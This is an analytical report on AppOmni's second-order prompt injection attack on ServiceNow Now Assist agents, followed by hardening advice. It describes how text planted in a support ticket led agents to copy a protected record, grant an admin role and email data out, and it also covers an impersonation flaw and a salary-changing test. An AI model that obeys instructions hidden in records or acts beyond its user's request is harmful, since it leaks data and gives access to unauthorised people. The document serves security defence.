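# AppOmni's second-order prompt injection attack on ServiceNow Now Assist agents

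## How ServiceNow's AI agents pass work to one another

In a second-order prompt injection attack, an attacker saves text in a record, and the text changes what a system built around a language model does when it later reads that record for somebody else. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni described such an attack against Now Assist, the generative AI product of the business software company ServiceNow. A planted support ticket led an administrator's AI agents to copy a record that the ticket's writer had no permission to read. The attack relies on the agents' ability to hand unfinished tasks to one another, which ServiceNow turns on by default. ServiceNow (2026) has since combined Now Assist with other products as ServiceNow Otto, and its newer documentation uses that name.

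### Tickets, roles and access control lists

Companies use ServiceNow's cloud platform for routine IT support, employee services and customer service. Moeckel (2025), in *ServiceNow, Inc*, put the number of customers at more than 8,400, including over 85% of the Fortune 500.

Much of that work is passed along as tickets. For example, an employee who can't reach the company network from home can open an incident, ServiceNow's ticket for something broken, by typing a few lines into the description field and submitting it. According to ServiceNow's *Exploring Incident Management* (2025), any user can open an incident, and reports can also come in by email, phone or chat. The platform saves each incident as a task record. The service desk then gives it a category, sets a priority based on its impact and urgency, and assigns it to a technician, who fixes the fault and closes the record. The description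 field keeps the employee's text throughout.

What each person can do with the record depends first on their roles, which are bundles of permissions that an administrator assigns. The employee in accounts needs no special role to report a fault. The technician has the itil role, which ServiceNow's *System roles* (2026) describes as the standard one for help-desk staff. Its holders can open, update and close incidents. The admin role gives access to nearly all features and data, because an administrator passes role checks and can override most access rules. ServiceNow warns customers to grant it carefully.

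Those access rules are access control lists, or ACLs. Each one specifies a resource (a table, a single field, a subset of records), an operation such as reading or writing, and the conditions a user must meet. ServiceNow's *Exploring Access Control Lists* (2024) gives the example of a rule that lets users update an incident only if they have logged in and hold the itil role, and the incident is still open. To access a record, a user must satisfy a rule for the table and another for the field. A user who fails a read rule can't see the record in a list or form, or fetch it through a programming interface.

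ServiceNow also ships a default script that filters incidents before the database returns them. In the version shown in ServiceNow's *Restricting record access*, a user without the itil role gets only the incidents where they are the caller, opened the ticket or are on its watch list. So the employee in accounts can read their own ticket about the network but not a colleague's ticket about a payroll dispute. If text from the payroll ticket appeared in the network ticket's description, the employee could read it there.

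### Instructions and data in one prompt

ServiceNow's *Explore AI agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as a set of instructions for a large language model together with the tools to carry out a task. A tool is one action that the agent can take, such as reading a record, updating it, searching the web or sending an email. An agent can do only what its tools allow, so one with a tool for reading incidents but none for changing them can summarise an incident but not edit it.

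To summarise the ticket, the software assembles a prompt from the agent's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the description field. The model then continues that text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Prompt injection is possible because, if the description contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may act on it as though the agent's developer or user had written it.

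SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a good remedy. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and a badly written program pastes it into a command to the database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's value separately, so that the database can't interpret the value as code. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an instruction and another as content.

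Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training models to prioritize the real instructions, labeling untrusted passages, or running a filter that looks for attacks, as ServiceNow does with its Guardian feature. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and untrusted text to a technology that lacks one, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, takes the same view of current models.

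McHugh distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in something the system will read later, such as a support ticket. AppOmni uses "second-order" for indirect injection in which the text sits in a stored record until another user's agent reads it. The term has a precedent in second-order SQL injection, where a program saves a hostile string safely and another part of the program later pastes it into a query and runs it. Likewise, the text planted in a ticket has no effect until an agent opens the ticket.

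According to AppOmni, the agents most at risk are those that read field values that came from someone other than the person who invoked them. Nearly every help desk ticket has such fields, since help desk staff handle requests from other people.

### Three conditions for agent discovery

ServiceNow agents can cooperate in two ways. In an agentic workflow, a builder sets a goal in advance and creates the agents that will work on it. ServiceNow's example of cooperation is a password reset, in which one agent interprets the request, another verifies the account details, a third runs a security check, and a fourth resets the password and notifies the user. With agent discovery, when an agent can't finish a task alone, the platform looks for another that can help, even if nobody placed the two in a workflow together.

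AppOmni found that discovery depends on three settings, and that all three were on by default.

The language model has to support agent discovery. AppOmni names Now LLM, ServiceNow's own model, as the default for agents in conversation, with Azure OpenAI as the alternative, but a reference page for AI agents (ServiceNow, 2025) lists azure_openai as the default provider. The two may refer to different settings or different releases of the platform. The difference matters little for the attack, because AppOmni reports that both models support discovery without any change by the customer.

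The agents must also belong to the same team, which is a group of agents that the platform records in a separate table. When someone deploys several agents to the same chat channel, such as the standard Virtual Agent or the Now Assist Developer panel, the platform automatically puts them in one team. According to AppOmni, this often happens without users realising it.

Finally, each agent has to be discoverable, and publishing an agent marks it as discoverable. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (2026) defines a discoverable agent as one that starts when it matches what the user typed. AppOmni found that the same status also makes the agent available to other agents on its team, which an administrator might not guess from ServiceNow's definition.

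Together, these defaults mean that an administrator who publishes two agents to the same channel for unrelated purposes also connects them, even if neither agent's instructions mention the other.

### One request from start to finish

Two components connect the agents. AppOmni says most users, and even platform administrators, don't realise these components exist. The AiA ReAct Engine assigns tasks to the agents and passes information between them. The Orchestrator finds a suitable agent when the engine needs one. "ReAct" is short for reasoning and acting, and TechTarget's *How ReAct agents can transform the enterprise* describes the method as a loop in which the model assesses the situation, picks an action, and uses the result to decide what to do next.

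Suppose the technician who picks up the network ticket types into the chat panel: summarise this incident and open a follow-up task for the network team. Two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents are on the channel. One, the Categorize ITSM incident AI agent, can read incidents and summarise them. The other, the Record Management AI agent, can read, create and update task records, a family that includes incidents. With the components as AppOmni describes them, the request would run roughly like this:

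1. The platform matches the technician's words to the categorising agent, and the engine gives it the task.
2. The agent uses its tool to read the ticket. The employee's description is now part of the text that the model is working from.
3. The agent produces the summary. It has no tool for creating a record, so half of the request remains undone.
4. The engine calls on the Orchestrator, which searches the discoverable agents on that channel's team and selects the record-management agent.
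5. The engine delegates the remaining work. The second agent creates the follow-up task, at once if its tool runs in autonomous mode, or after the technician approves if the tool is in supervised mode.
6. The result comes back through the engine, and the technician sees a summary and a new task number.

ServiceNow's own account divides the work slightly differently. ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* (2026) describes the Orchestrator as the central manager, which coordinates the agents, keeps their tasks in order, and helps when an agent runs into difficulty. ServiceNow's *What is agentic AI?* adds that agents report their results to the orchestrating agent, which may change the plan or reassign the work. In both descriptions, the platform brings in another agent when one cannot finish its task.

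By default, ServiceNow also lets short-term memory persist between executions in the same conversation, and stores it as a summary.

In the harmless case, the technician's request created the need for a second agent. But by the third step, the model's prompt also contains the employee's words. A sentence in the ticket saying that the job requires another change to a record could create the same need, and the search for a capable agent would go ahead in the same way. Discovery thus weakens the protection one might expect from giving each agent few tools, because the categorising agent still can't write to a record but can pass the work to an agent that can.

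### Whose permissions the agents use

The record-management agent has a tool for updating records. Whether an update succeeds depends on the identity the agent runs under, and ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) describes two options for that identity.

By default, an agent runs as the dynamic user, which means it takes on the identity and roles of whoever or whatever invoked it. Its builder can restrict the roles it may inherit through role masking, which ServiceNow's newer documentation calls role filtering. An automated trigger, a workflow or a parent agent can also invoke an agent, so permissions can pass down a chain of agents. In the example, both agents would work with the technician's itil role. If an administrator had typed the same request, both would have the admin role and its power to override access rules.

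The alternative is an AI user, a dedicated account whose roles stay the same no matter who invokes the agent. ServiceNow recommends the dynamic user unless there is a specific need for an AI user, such as an agent that must do something its invokers can't. An AI user with few roles limits what the agent can do even when an administrator invokes it, but one with many roles lets the agent do things for a junior employee that the employee couldn't do directly.

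ACLs apply to agents as well as records. An ACL on a record governs access to its data, while an ACL on an agent governs only who may invoke the agent, not what it does afterwards. ServiceNow calls this a common source of confusion. If an employee plants an instruction in a ticket, the agent's ACL doesn't stop them, because they never invoke the agent. When the agent tries to read a record the employee can't access, the platform checks the record's ACL against the administrator's roles and allows the read, so the data leaks even though both ACLs work as designed.

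Security engineers have called this the confused deputy problem since the 1980s. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate rights that someone without those rights can steer. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user supplied the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills with debugging output.

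Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and its user's, and no way to keep them separate. A Now Assist agent running as a dynamic user has only the authority of the person who invoked it, but it can't reliably distinguish that person's request from instructions in the ticket's text.

That makes the modern version of the confused deputy harder to repair. Programmers can fix an ordinary one by requiring it to specify whose authority it is using for each action. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a misled model could do. David C also credits an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista with the rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under the dynamic-user default, a Now Assist agent that reads an employee's ticket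 for an administrator keeps the administrator's privileges.

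## What AppOmni tested and how ServiceNow answered

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, built the attack on a ServiceNow instance he had set up himself. His account, which AppOmni published on 19 November 2025, describes one test in some detail and mentions two others.

### The planted ticket

Costello deployed several agents to a chat channel that only the administrator could use. The test relied on two of them, the ready-made categorising and record-management agents from the technician's example. Costello also created a second account with almost no rights. It could open tickets, but ACLs stopped it from reading anybody else's, including one numbered INC0000001. The aim was to let the second account read that ticket's description.

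From the low-privileged account, Costello opened a new ticket, INC0000002, and wrote instructions for AI agents in its description field. The instructions presented the theft as a step in the agent's job. The agent had to fetch the protected ticket's description and copy it into the ticket it was reading before returning to its original task. If it couldn't do this alone, it was free to find other agents that could.

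The attacker can always read their own ticket, so copying the data there gets around the ACL without any outgoing email or web connection. Because the injected text lets the agent resume its original task, the administrator may still get the answer they wanted and so have less reason to look at what else happened. The text's suggestion about finding help can lead the platform to use agent discovery.

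After that, the attacker only had to wait for the administrator to give the categorising agent an ordinary task that involved reading INC0000002. When the agent read the record, it treated the planted text as part of the task. The record-management agent was on the same team and had the tools to copy the text, so the platform could recruit it. The description of INC0000001 ended up in INC0000002, where the low-privileged user could read it. ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout.

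AppOmni describes the other two results in one sentence each. With more complex prompts, Costello got an agent to assign the admin role to a malicious user. On an instance that could send email, Costello also got agents to email data out. AppOmni doesn't say which agents or tools carried out these actions.

The admin role is the more serious result and the harder one to explain. AppOmni describes the record-management agent as limited to task records, and ServiceNow keeps role assignments in a different table. But in a later report on a separate flaw, AppOmni says the same agent's tool for creating records can write to any table. That would explain how an agent could grant a role, if Costello used that tool.

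### Low-privileged agents or a low-privileged person

In AppOmni's main test, both agents ran under the dynamic-user default, so they had the rights of the administrator who invoked them. The agents had different tools, and the low-privileged party was the person who wrote the ticket. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* summarises the finding as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, which doesn't match this test.

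AppOmni's own conclusion adds to the confusion by warning of tasks moving from low-privileged agents to more powerful ones. TechRadar goes further, illustrating the attack with a "Workflow Triage Agent" that passes a request to a "Data Retrieval Agent", neither of which appears in AppOmni's report.

Even the difference in tools was a little smaller than AppOmni suggests. ServiceNow's *Example AI agent* reproduces the instructions for the Categorize ITSM incident AI agent, which end with the agent updating the incident's category, subcategory and affected equipment. So the agent could probably write to a few fields, though the instructions don't tell it to open a second ticket or rewrite a description.

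Costello's set-up was vulnerable because agents with an administrator's rights were reading text from someone who had hardly any rights. An administrator who checks their own instance for an agent with a more powerful account than the others would miss this problem.

### Were the default settings enough?

The Hacker News reported that attackers could exploit Now Assist's default configurations. Agent discovery was on by default, but AppOmni states that the attacks succeed only when the agents' tools also run fully autonomously.

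According to ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* (July 2025), a supervised tool needs a person's input while it runs. If the record-management agent's tools had been supervised, the administrator should have had a chance to stop the copying.

The available evidence suggests that supervised execution was the usual default, but it doesn't show whether the tool that mattered in the attack was set that way. ServiceNow's developer reference *AiAgent* gives "copilot" as the default execution mode for a tool attached to an agent, with "autopilot" as the alternative. These look like internal names for supervised and autonomous. However, the default applies only if the tool's builder leaves the setting unchanged, and ServiceNow could have shipped its own agents with a different setting.

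While investigating the separate flaw, Costello found that the record-management agent's tool for creating records was in supervised mode. Copying text into an existing ticket requires an update, though, and neither AppOmni nor ServiceNow says which mode the agent's update tool shipped in. The categorising agent's instructions forbid it to ask the user for input, which suggests that ServiceNow expected at least this agent to work without interruption, but they don't show which execution mode its tools used.

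A system property can also override supervision. According to AppOmni, when an administrator sets this property to true, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all of its tools autonomously. ServiceNow describes the property as a way to run whole agentic workflows without supervision. Both companies say it is false by default.

Most likely, three defaults connected the agents, but someone still had to set the record-management agent's tools to autonomous mode. AppOmni's report is consistent with this, since it lists "tool setup options" among the settings that made the attack possible. If so, a customer who had changed nothing would have seen a request for approval before the data moved. Costello told the press that organisations not closely examining their configurations are "likely already at risk", but that would be true only of those that had also let a powerful tool run unsupervised.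 AppOmni doesn't estimate how many had.

### How far to trust the result

One researcher, AppOmni's Costello, ran the test. AppOmni doesn't report how many times Costello tried the attack, how often it worked, or which language model the agents used. A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so a success shows that the attack is possible, but customers can infer very little from it about how often it would work.

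AppOmni's claim that the attacks succeeded with ServiceNow's protection on is also weaker than it sounds. The protection is a filter called Guardian, which can either log a suspected injection or block it, and AppOmni says only that it was enabled. If Guardian was set to block, it missed the planted text. If it was set to log, it may have caught the text and let it through as configured, in which case the test is no evidence against the filter. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* repeats the claim without mentioning the two settings.

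AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the findings, because a company that sells monitoring benefits when ServiceNow's defaults look dangerous. On the day it published the research, AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors Now Assist agents, blocks prompt injections and quarantines users who attempt them. According to the announcement, AppOmni's research powers the new features, and Costello writes that he built the product. AppOmni's customers do get AgentGuard at no extra cost.

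None of this casts doubt on the central finding, because ServiceNow confirmed the mechanism even though it had reason to dispute it. ServiceNow also documents that agents can recruit one another and that they act with the permissions of the user who invoked them. Nobody outside AppOmni has confirmed the attack's reliability or the two brief results about the admin role and the emails.

There is no public report of anyone using the attack on a real company. *AI Agents*, the profile of the ServiceNow product in MIT's AI Agent Index, mentions AppOmni's work under known incidents but labels it "risk research, not an incident report". It also found no published safety evaluations or third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents, which leaves little to compare Costello's result with. The lack of known victims is mildly reassuring at best, because an agent using an administrator's rights to edit a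 ticket looks much like an administrator editing one, and a company that wasn't watching its agents could easily miss it.

### ServiceNow's answer, and the flaw it patched

Costello took the findings to ServiceNow's security team before publishing. The team replied that the behaviour was intended, and updated the platform's documentation to make the settings clearer. The Hacker News reported the same response. TechRadar, citing The Hacker News, added that ServiceNow wouldn't make any changes, which The Hacker News had not reported.

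It isn't publicly known which page ServiceNow changed. It may be *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, which was updated on 23 November 2025, four days after AppOmni's report. That page advises customers to consider supervised mode for agents that can perform sensitive or critical actions. The timing suggests a link, but neither company has connected the page to Costello's findings.

ServiceNow responded very differently to another vulnerability Costello discovered, CVE-2025-12420, which AppOmni calls BodySnatcher. It let somebody who hadn't logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user could do. Costello reported it on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official public record of the vulnerability, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

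The cause was a mistake in how ServiceNow checked identities. ServiceNow had added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own. Each connection accepted the same secret at every customer, and a caller who knew the secret could impersonate any user by supplying that user's email address, without a password or second factor. AppOmni describes how Costello used this to pose as an administrator, start the Record Management AI agent, and have it create a new account with the admin role.

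The agent's tool was supervised, so it asked for confirmation before each step. Supervision didn't stop the attack because the platform mistook the attacker for the administrator and accepted the attacker's approval. In the planted-ticket attack, the attacker isn't part of the conversation, so a request for approval would go to the real administrator.

The impersonation flaw is separate from the prompt injection attack, though Costello found both and CyberScoop covered them in one article. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed no account, planted text, second agent or action by an administrator. It was also a defect that ServiceNow could fix, by replacing the shared secret. ServiceNow told CyberScoop it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the official record in January 2026.

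As part of the repair, ServiceNow also removed the Record Management AI agent from customers' instances. This had a side effect on the planted-ticket attack, because half of Costello's demonstration depended on that agent. ServiceNow didn't change agent discovery, and customers could still build agents with the same powers. ServiceNow's later *Record management AI agent* (August 2026) describes an agent of the same name that shows the user a record and changes it only if the user approves. ServiceNow doesn't say whether this is the old agent restored.

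### Customer configuration or unsafe default

ServiceNow patched one of Costello's findings and documented the other. Whether it was right to treat them differently depends on how much responsibility customers should bear for settings that are on by default.

ServiceNow has a decent case. AppOmni itself writes that the attack was "entirely enabled by controllable configurations". No access rule failed, and nobody got past a login. An administrator can put agents in separate teams or require approval for a tool, and ServiceNow can't know in advance which agents a particular company wants to work together. Discovery is useful because nobody has to build a workflow for every combination of agents. And if tools do start out supervised, the customer removed a human approval step that ServiceNow had put between the planted text and the stolen data.

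Costello agrees that the software behaved as designed, and finds that alarming. In comments that The Hacker News published, Costello said the attack "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options, which are "easy to overlook". Customers who overlook these options may not know that a connection exists, and so may be unable to weigh its risks.

Autonomous mode was the customer's choice, but this supports ServiceNow less than it first appears to, because the customer may have made that choice with only one agent in mind. Someone building a record-management agent might reasonably let it update tickets without asking, because its users are trusted staff who will tell it what to update. Discovery then makes the same tool available to every other agent on the team, including one whose whole job is to read text from strangers, which the builder never decided to allow.

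Customers can change the settings, but the term "customer configuration" is misleading because it implies that they would know to. Calling the behavior "intended" is also misleading. ServiceNow intended its agents to find one another, but it presumably didn't intend an employee to read a ticket that the access rules had closed to them, and the first intention doesn't excuse that result. ServiceNow could have kept discovery but left it off until an administrator chose to connect particular agents, though this would have been somewhat less convenient for customers.

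Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, reports a related failure described by Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer. In an internal security test the year before, ServiceNow's staff got an AI agent to change employees' salaries. The agent was meant for routine HR requests, but it had access to a function that could write to the compensation database, and nothing stopped it from using that function when prompted in the right way.

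Cross attributes this second-hand account to an interview that Casey gave to Analytics India Magazine, and doesn't say whether the testers typed to the agent directly or planted text for it to find. Cross also doesn't mention a second agent, so the test doesn't repeat Costello's. It does show that ServiceNow's own people got an agent to misuse a tool it should never have had.

According to Cross, Casey's lesson was that the fault lay in the agent's permissions, not the model. ServiceNow told AppOmni something close to this, but it doesn't fit well with the default settings, because discovery lets an agent use the tools of other agents on its team as well as its own.

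## Configuring a ServiceNow instance against the attack

Because one agent can use another's tools, an administrator has to look at what each team of agents can do together. Several settings limit the attack, but none is enough alone. An administrator with time for only one change should require human approval for the tools that write records or send email, because AppOmni reports that the attack works only when tools run without approval. If there is time for more, it makes sense to start by finding out which agents are exposed.

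### List the agents that read other people's text

Among the tables that ServiceNow installs with its agents, `sn_aia_team_member` shows which agents are on which team, and `sn_aia_agent_tool_m2m` shows which tools each agent has. For each team, the administrator can list the agents that read text written by someone other than the user, and the tools that change records, assign roles or send messages. A team that has both is potentially open to the attack. On Costello's channel, the first list would have included the categorising agent, and the second would have included the record-management agent's update tool.

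Comments, incoming emails and attachments can contain instructions, just as ticket descriptions can. Agents that start automatically deserve particular attention. The events that can start one include a new record, a changed record and an incoming email, according to TJL, a ServiceNow employee who writes on the company's community forum. If the categorising agent had used such a trigger, the attacker could have started it just by submitting the ticket, though it might then have run with different rights.

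Some customers can get a quicker overview from AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's governance product. ServiceNow's *Security & Privacy tab in AI Control Tower* (2026) describes an access map of the relationships between agents, workflows and tools. The team table is still worth checking, because discovery can connect agents that no workflow links.

Making the list takes time and changes nothing by itself. The list also goes out of date when someone publishes another agent to the same channel, because the platform automatically adds that agent to the team.

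### Split the teams

AppOmni recommends that each team contain only the agents needed for one task. If Costello's two agents had been on separate teams, the Orchestrator couldn't have found the record-management agent to carry out the planted instructions. The copy would then have failed, unless the categorising agent could have made it with its own tools.

The platform groups agents into teams by channel, so the simplest way to separate two agents is to deploy them to different chat assistants. The administrator opens each agent in AI Agent Studio, ServiceNow's tool for building agents, and chooses its assistants under "Select channels and status". The administrator can then check the team table to see whether the agents are on separate teams.

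Splitting teams also stops useful cooperation between agents. A technician who wants a summary and a follow-up task may have to ask in two places, or wait for someone to build a workflow. Splitting doesn't help when a single agent both reads untrusted text and writes records, and a hijacked agent can still do anything its remaining teammates can.

If a ready-made agent has a tool nobody needs, removing the tool is more reliable. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* (2026) list this option as available starting with Patch 3 of the Australia release, which came after Zurich and before the current release, Brazil.

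Discoverability is harder to configure with confidence. Assistant Designer, where administrators manage chat assistants, has a switch called Discoverable. ServiceNow defines the switch only in terms of what users type, so it may not control whether other agents can find an agent.

Turning off an agent's Discoverable setting probably stops other agents on its team from calling on it, since AppOmni and ServiceNow both say an agent becomes discoverable when someone publishes it to an assistant. An administrator can check this in a test instance by turning the setting off for one agent, giving another agent on the team a task that only the first can do, and looking in the logs to see whether the first agent ran. If the setting does block other agents, it may also stop users from reaching the agent by typing a request.

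The system property `sn_nowassist_va.router_redirect_va_agentic` also controls discovery in Virtual Agent. Setting it to NEVER makes Virtual Agent answer questions without using any agents, which would stop the attack there but also remove the agents' useful functions.

### Choose identities and mask roles

In Costello's test, both agents had the administrator's full rights. Role masking can remove some of those rights. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says the feature arrived in December 2025 with Zurich Patch 4, after AppOmni published the test.

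The administrator opens the agent's security settings, keeps the dynamic user as the agent's identity, and selects the approved roles. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026), the agent then runs only with the approved roles that the invoking user also has.

Suppose an administrator has three roles, called admin, ticket_read and ticket_write, and both agents' approved lists contain the two ticket roles. The agents run with:

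{admin, ticket_read, ticket_write} ∩ {ticket_read, ticket_write} = {ticket_read, ticket_write}

A role mask that removes the admin role from these agents blocks the most serious of AppOmni's results, because an agent needs that role to give it to someone else. Copying one ticket's contents into another still works, because it requires only permission to read the first ticket and write to the second. The mask would stop the copying if the protected ticket required a further role, such as one reserved for payroll staff.

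A stricter list for the categorising agent, containing only ticket_read, might stop the copy too. That depends on whether its mask still applies after discovery brings in the record-management agent, whose list contains both ticket roles. There are two possibilities:

- If the mask carries over, the second agent gets {ticket_read} ∩ {ticket_read, ticket_write} = {ticket_read}. It can't write, so the copy fails. A technician's legitimate request for a follow-up task would fail as well.
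- If the second agent starts again from the administrator's roles, it gets {ticket_read, ticket_write}, and the copy succeeds.

ServiceNow doesn't document which of these happens. According to its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026), the platform first applies the workflow's mask inside a workflow, then applies the agent's mask to the remaining roles, and then applies any mask on a skill the agent uses as a tool. The document doesn't cover agents connected through discovery.

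ServiceNow says a parent agent can invoke a dynamic-user agent, which suggests that the parent's mask might carry over to the agents it invokes. AppOmni, writing before role masking existed, found that agents run with the rights of the user who started the conversation. Until customers have tested this on their own instance, it is safer to assume that each agent has only its own mask, so every agent on the team needs one.

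An agent's configuration can also cause masking to fail. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* (2026) explains that an administrator with elevated access can tick "allow all roles" for a particular agent, removing the requirement to mask it. ServiceNow advises against this. The table `sys_agent_access_role_configuration` shows where administrators have done it.

Script tools need a separate check, because GlideRecord, the platform's ordinary database interface for scripts, doesn't enforce ACLs. If a script reads records with GlideRecord, removing roles from the agent may make no difference. Chen recommends GlideRecordSecure, which does enforce ACLs.

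The main drawback of masking is that administrators must work out which roles each agent needs, since an agent with too few will fail at legitimate tasks. An agent that only summarises tickets can instead run as an AI user with read-only access, but anyone who can invoke the agent may then see whatever that account can read. Administrators can also open the chat from an ordinary help-desk account so that the agents don't inherit an admin role.

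### Why ACLs on the agents don't help

Chen reports that Zurich Patch 1 added settings to AI Agent Studio that control who can discover and use each agent. These settings wouldn't have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator invoked the agents.

The newer deny-by-default rule has the same limitation. It stops everyone from invoking an agent or workflow that lacks its own ACL, but once somebody creates an ACL that admits administrators, an administrator's request goes through as before. ServiceNow introduced the rule in the Australia release for newly activated instances, while customers who upgrade have to opt in. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* (2025) also list it under Zurich Patch 10.

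Restricting who can invoke an agent is still sensible, because it leaves an attacker with fewer people whose rights the agent might use.

### Require approval for writing and sending

Supervised mode would have required the administrator to approve Costello's copy, and AppOmni recommends it for any tool that creates, reads, updates or deletes records, or sends email. Approving every read would make a summarising agent tedious to use, so a reasonable compromise is to supervise writes and anything that sends text outside the instance, including web searches, since a query can contain stolen text.

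According to ServiceNow's documentation for the Brazil release, builders still choose autonomous or supervised mode for each tool. AI Control Tower had a chart comparing autonomous and supervised tools until ServiceNow removed it in Zurich Patch 7 (*Changes to Zurich features and products*, 2026). An administrator may therefore have to check each tool's mode individually.

The administrator should also confirm that the property that overrides supervision, `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`, is still false. If AppOmni's description is right, one harmless autonomous tool could remove the approval step from a dangerous tool on the same agent, even outside a workflow. ServiceNow's description mentions only agentic workflows, so the property may not affect agents outside them. Keeping the property false avoids the problem under either description.

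Supervision makes it difficult to run agents unattended. In *ServiceNow AI Agent Trigger Issue* (2025), a thread on ServiceNow's forum, users explain that a supervised tool waits for approval, which interrupts an automatic trigger. A company that wants agents to process tickets overnight will be tempted to make their tools autonomous. Those agents should have narrow roles and should not share a team with powerful agents.

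Approval also depends on how carefully the approver checks each change. In AppOmni's test, the planted text asked for a change to the same ticket the administrator had asked about, so the change could easily have looked like part of the administrator's request. To catch it, the administrator would need to read the new description and notice that it came from another ticket. Someone who approves dozens of updates a day may not look that closely.

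### Set Guardian to block

ServiceNow's *Configure security controls* (2026) calls Guardian "a runtime layer, not an access layer". Guardian inspects the text going into and out of the model but doesn't change which records an agent can read or write. If Guardian misses an injection, the agent still has all its roles and tools.

The settings are in Now Assist Admin, under Now Assist Guardian and then Prompt Injection. The administrator can choose between logging and blocking, and can set the confidence level required to flag an attempt. Low flags even slight hints of manipulation, while High flags only near-certain attempts. Costello's text looked like an ordinary work instruction, so a lower threshold might be more likely to catch it. It would probably also flag more harmless tickets, since employees often ask someone to update a record.

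ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026), last updated in March, gives "block and log" at medium severity as the default. The default doesn't cover custom skills or skills in the Platform category, so administrators have to configure both themselves. The older *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025), from July, describes logging as standard and blocking as optional. Guardian may therefore have been only logging during Costello's test, although the older document also mentions an error message when Guardian detects an attack.

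ServiceNow advises customers to start with logging and review test results before turning on blocking. This should reduce false alarms once blocking is on, but someone still has to turn it on.

Guardian has a separate switch for AI agents. ServiceNow's *Enable Now Assist Guardian for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a way to block offensive messages sent by human agents, so turning it on is no reason to expect protection from this attack, which hides instructions in a ticket.

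### Compare each task with the tools that ran

If the other settings fail, security teams can still detect the attack in the logs. `sn_aia_execution_plan` contains the plan for each task, including its objective, and `sn_aia_tools_execution` lists the tools that ran under that plan. AppOmni recommends comparing the two. In Costello's test, the logs should have shown a routine task on INC0000002, followed by a read of INC0000001, which the administrator hadn't mentioned, and then an update.

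It is important to check which records the agent visited as well as which tools it used. If the administrator had asked for an update to INC0000002, using the update tool would have looked normal, and the visit to INC0000001 would have been the main clue.

Reviewing logs takes staff time and may uncover a leak only after the attacker has read the copied text. Records of tool executions also expire after 13 months. Software can do part of the review. AppOmni sells AgentGuard for this purpose, and ServiceNow's *Combined AI Control Tower release notes for upgrades from Xanadu to Zurich* list a chart of "agent goal deviation" starting with Zurich Patch 7.

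ServiceNow's automatic limits are a poor substitute, because ServiceNow designed them to stop runaway agents from using up a customer's paid allowance. In TJL's example, an agent adds a note to a ticket, and that change starts the agent again. By default, the platform allows five matching executions that update a record within 15 minutes and aborts any more, but Costello's attack needed only one. Executions match if they have the same record and objective, and the same agent or workflow.

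The kill switch allows even more activity. According to ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), it detects automatic triggers that fire at least five times a day on each of at least 25 records, which is at least 125 firings a day. This must continue for three days, or at least 375 firings, before the switch can disable the trigger. Even then, the default mode, `warn_only`, only sends warning emails.

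An administrator typing in a chat panel doesn't fire an automatic trigger, so Costello's attack would have counted as zero triggers. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help much either, because agents routinely make single updates to single tickets.

TJL's emergency instructions for handling loops are also useful when a suspicious task is still running. The administrator deactivates any trigger that started the agent, filters `sn_aia_execution_plan` for plans in progress, and cancels the plan running the task.

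### Newer releases and the October 2026 controls

ServiceNow has added several of these protections since AppOmni's test, but no ServiceNow source presents them as a response to it. Chen says the kill switch's settings arrived in June 2026 with Australia Patch 3, and describes them as a way to control usage.

ServiceNow's Zurich Patch 4, which introduced role masking, also added a "Route" mode for when an agent needs another agent's help during a task.

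ServiceNow's *New features and products in Brazil* (2026), updated on 19 November, lists a way to test whether a given user can access an agent, and security controls for external agents and tool servers. The access test could help an administrator check ACLs, but it doesn't show what an agent will do after someone invokes it. None of the new features listed for AI Agent Studio changes discovery between agents.

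The controls ServiceNow announced in October 2026 address the problem more directly. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes AI Passport, a signed credential that specifies what an agent may do, which systems it can access and who is responsible for it. The platform checks these limits while the agent works. In ServiceNow's demonstration, a customer service agent issued an $18 refund automatically, but the platform rejected a $40 refund because it exceeded the threshold for human review. Companies can also pause an agent, restrict its tools or deactivate it.

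A passport that barred the record-management agent from changing tickets without review would have interrupted Costello's copy. But if the company wanted that agent to update tickets freely, every step of the copy could still be permitted, as it is with role masking. Gillin doesn't describe any check on who wrote the text that led the agent to act.

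## Checking other multi-agent products for the same weakness

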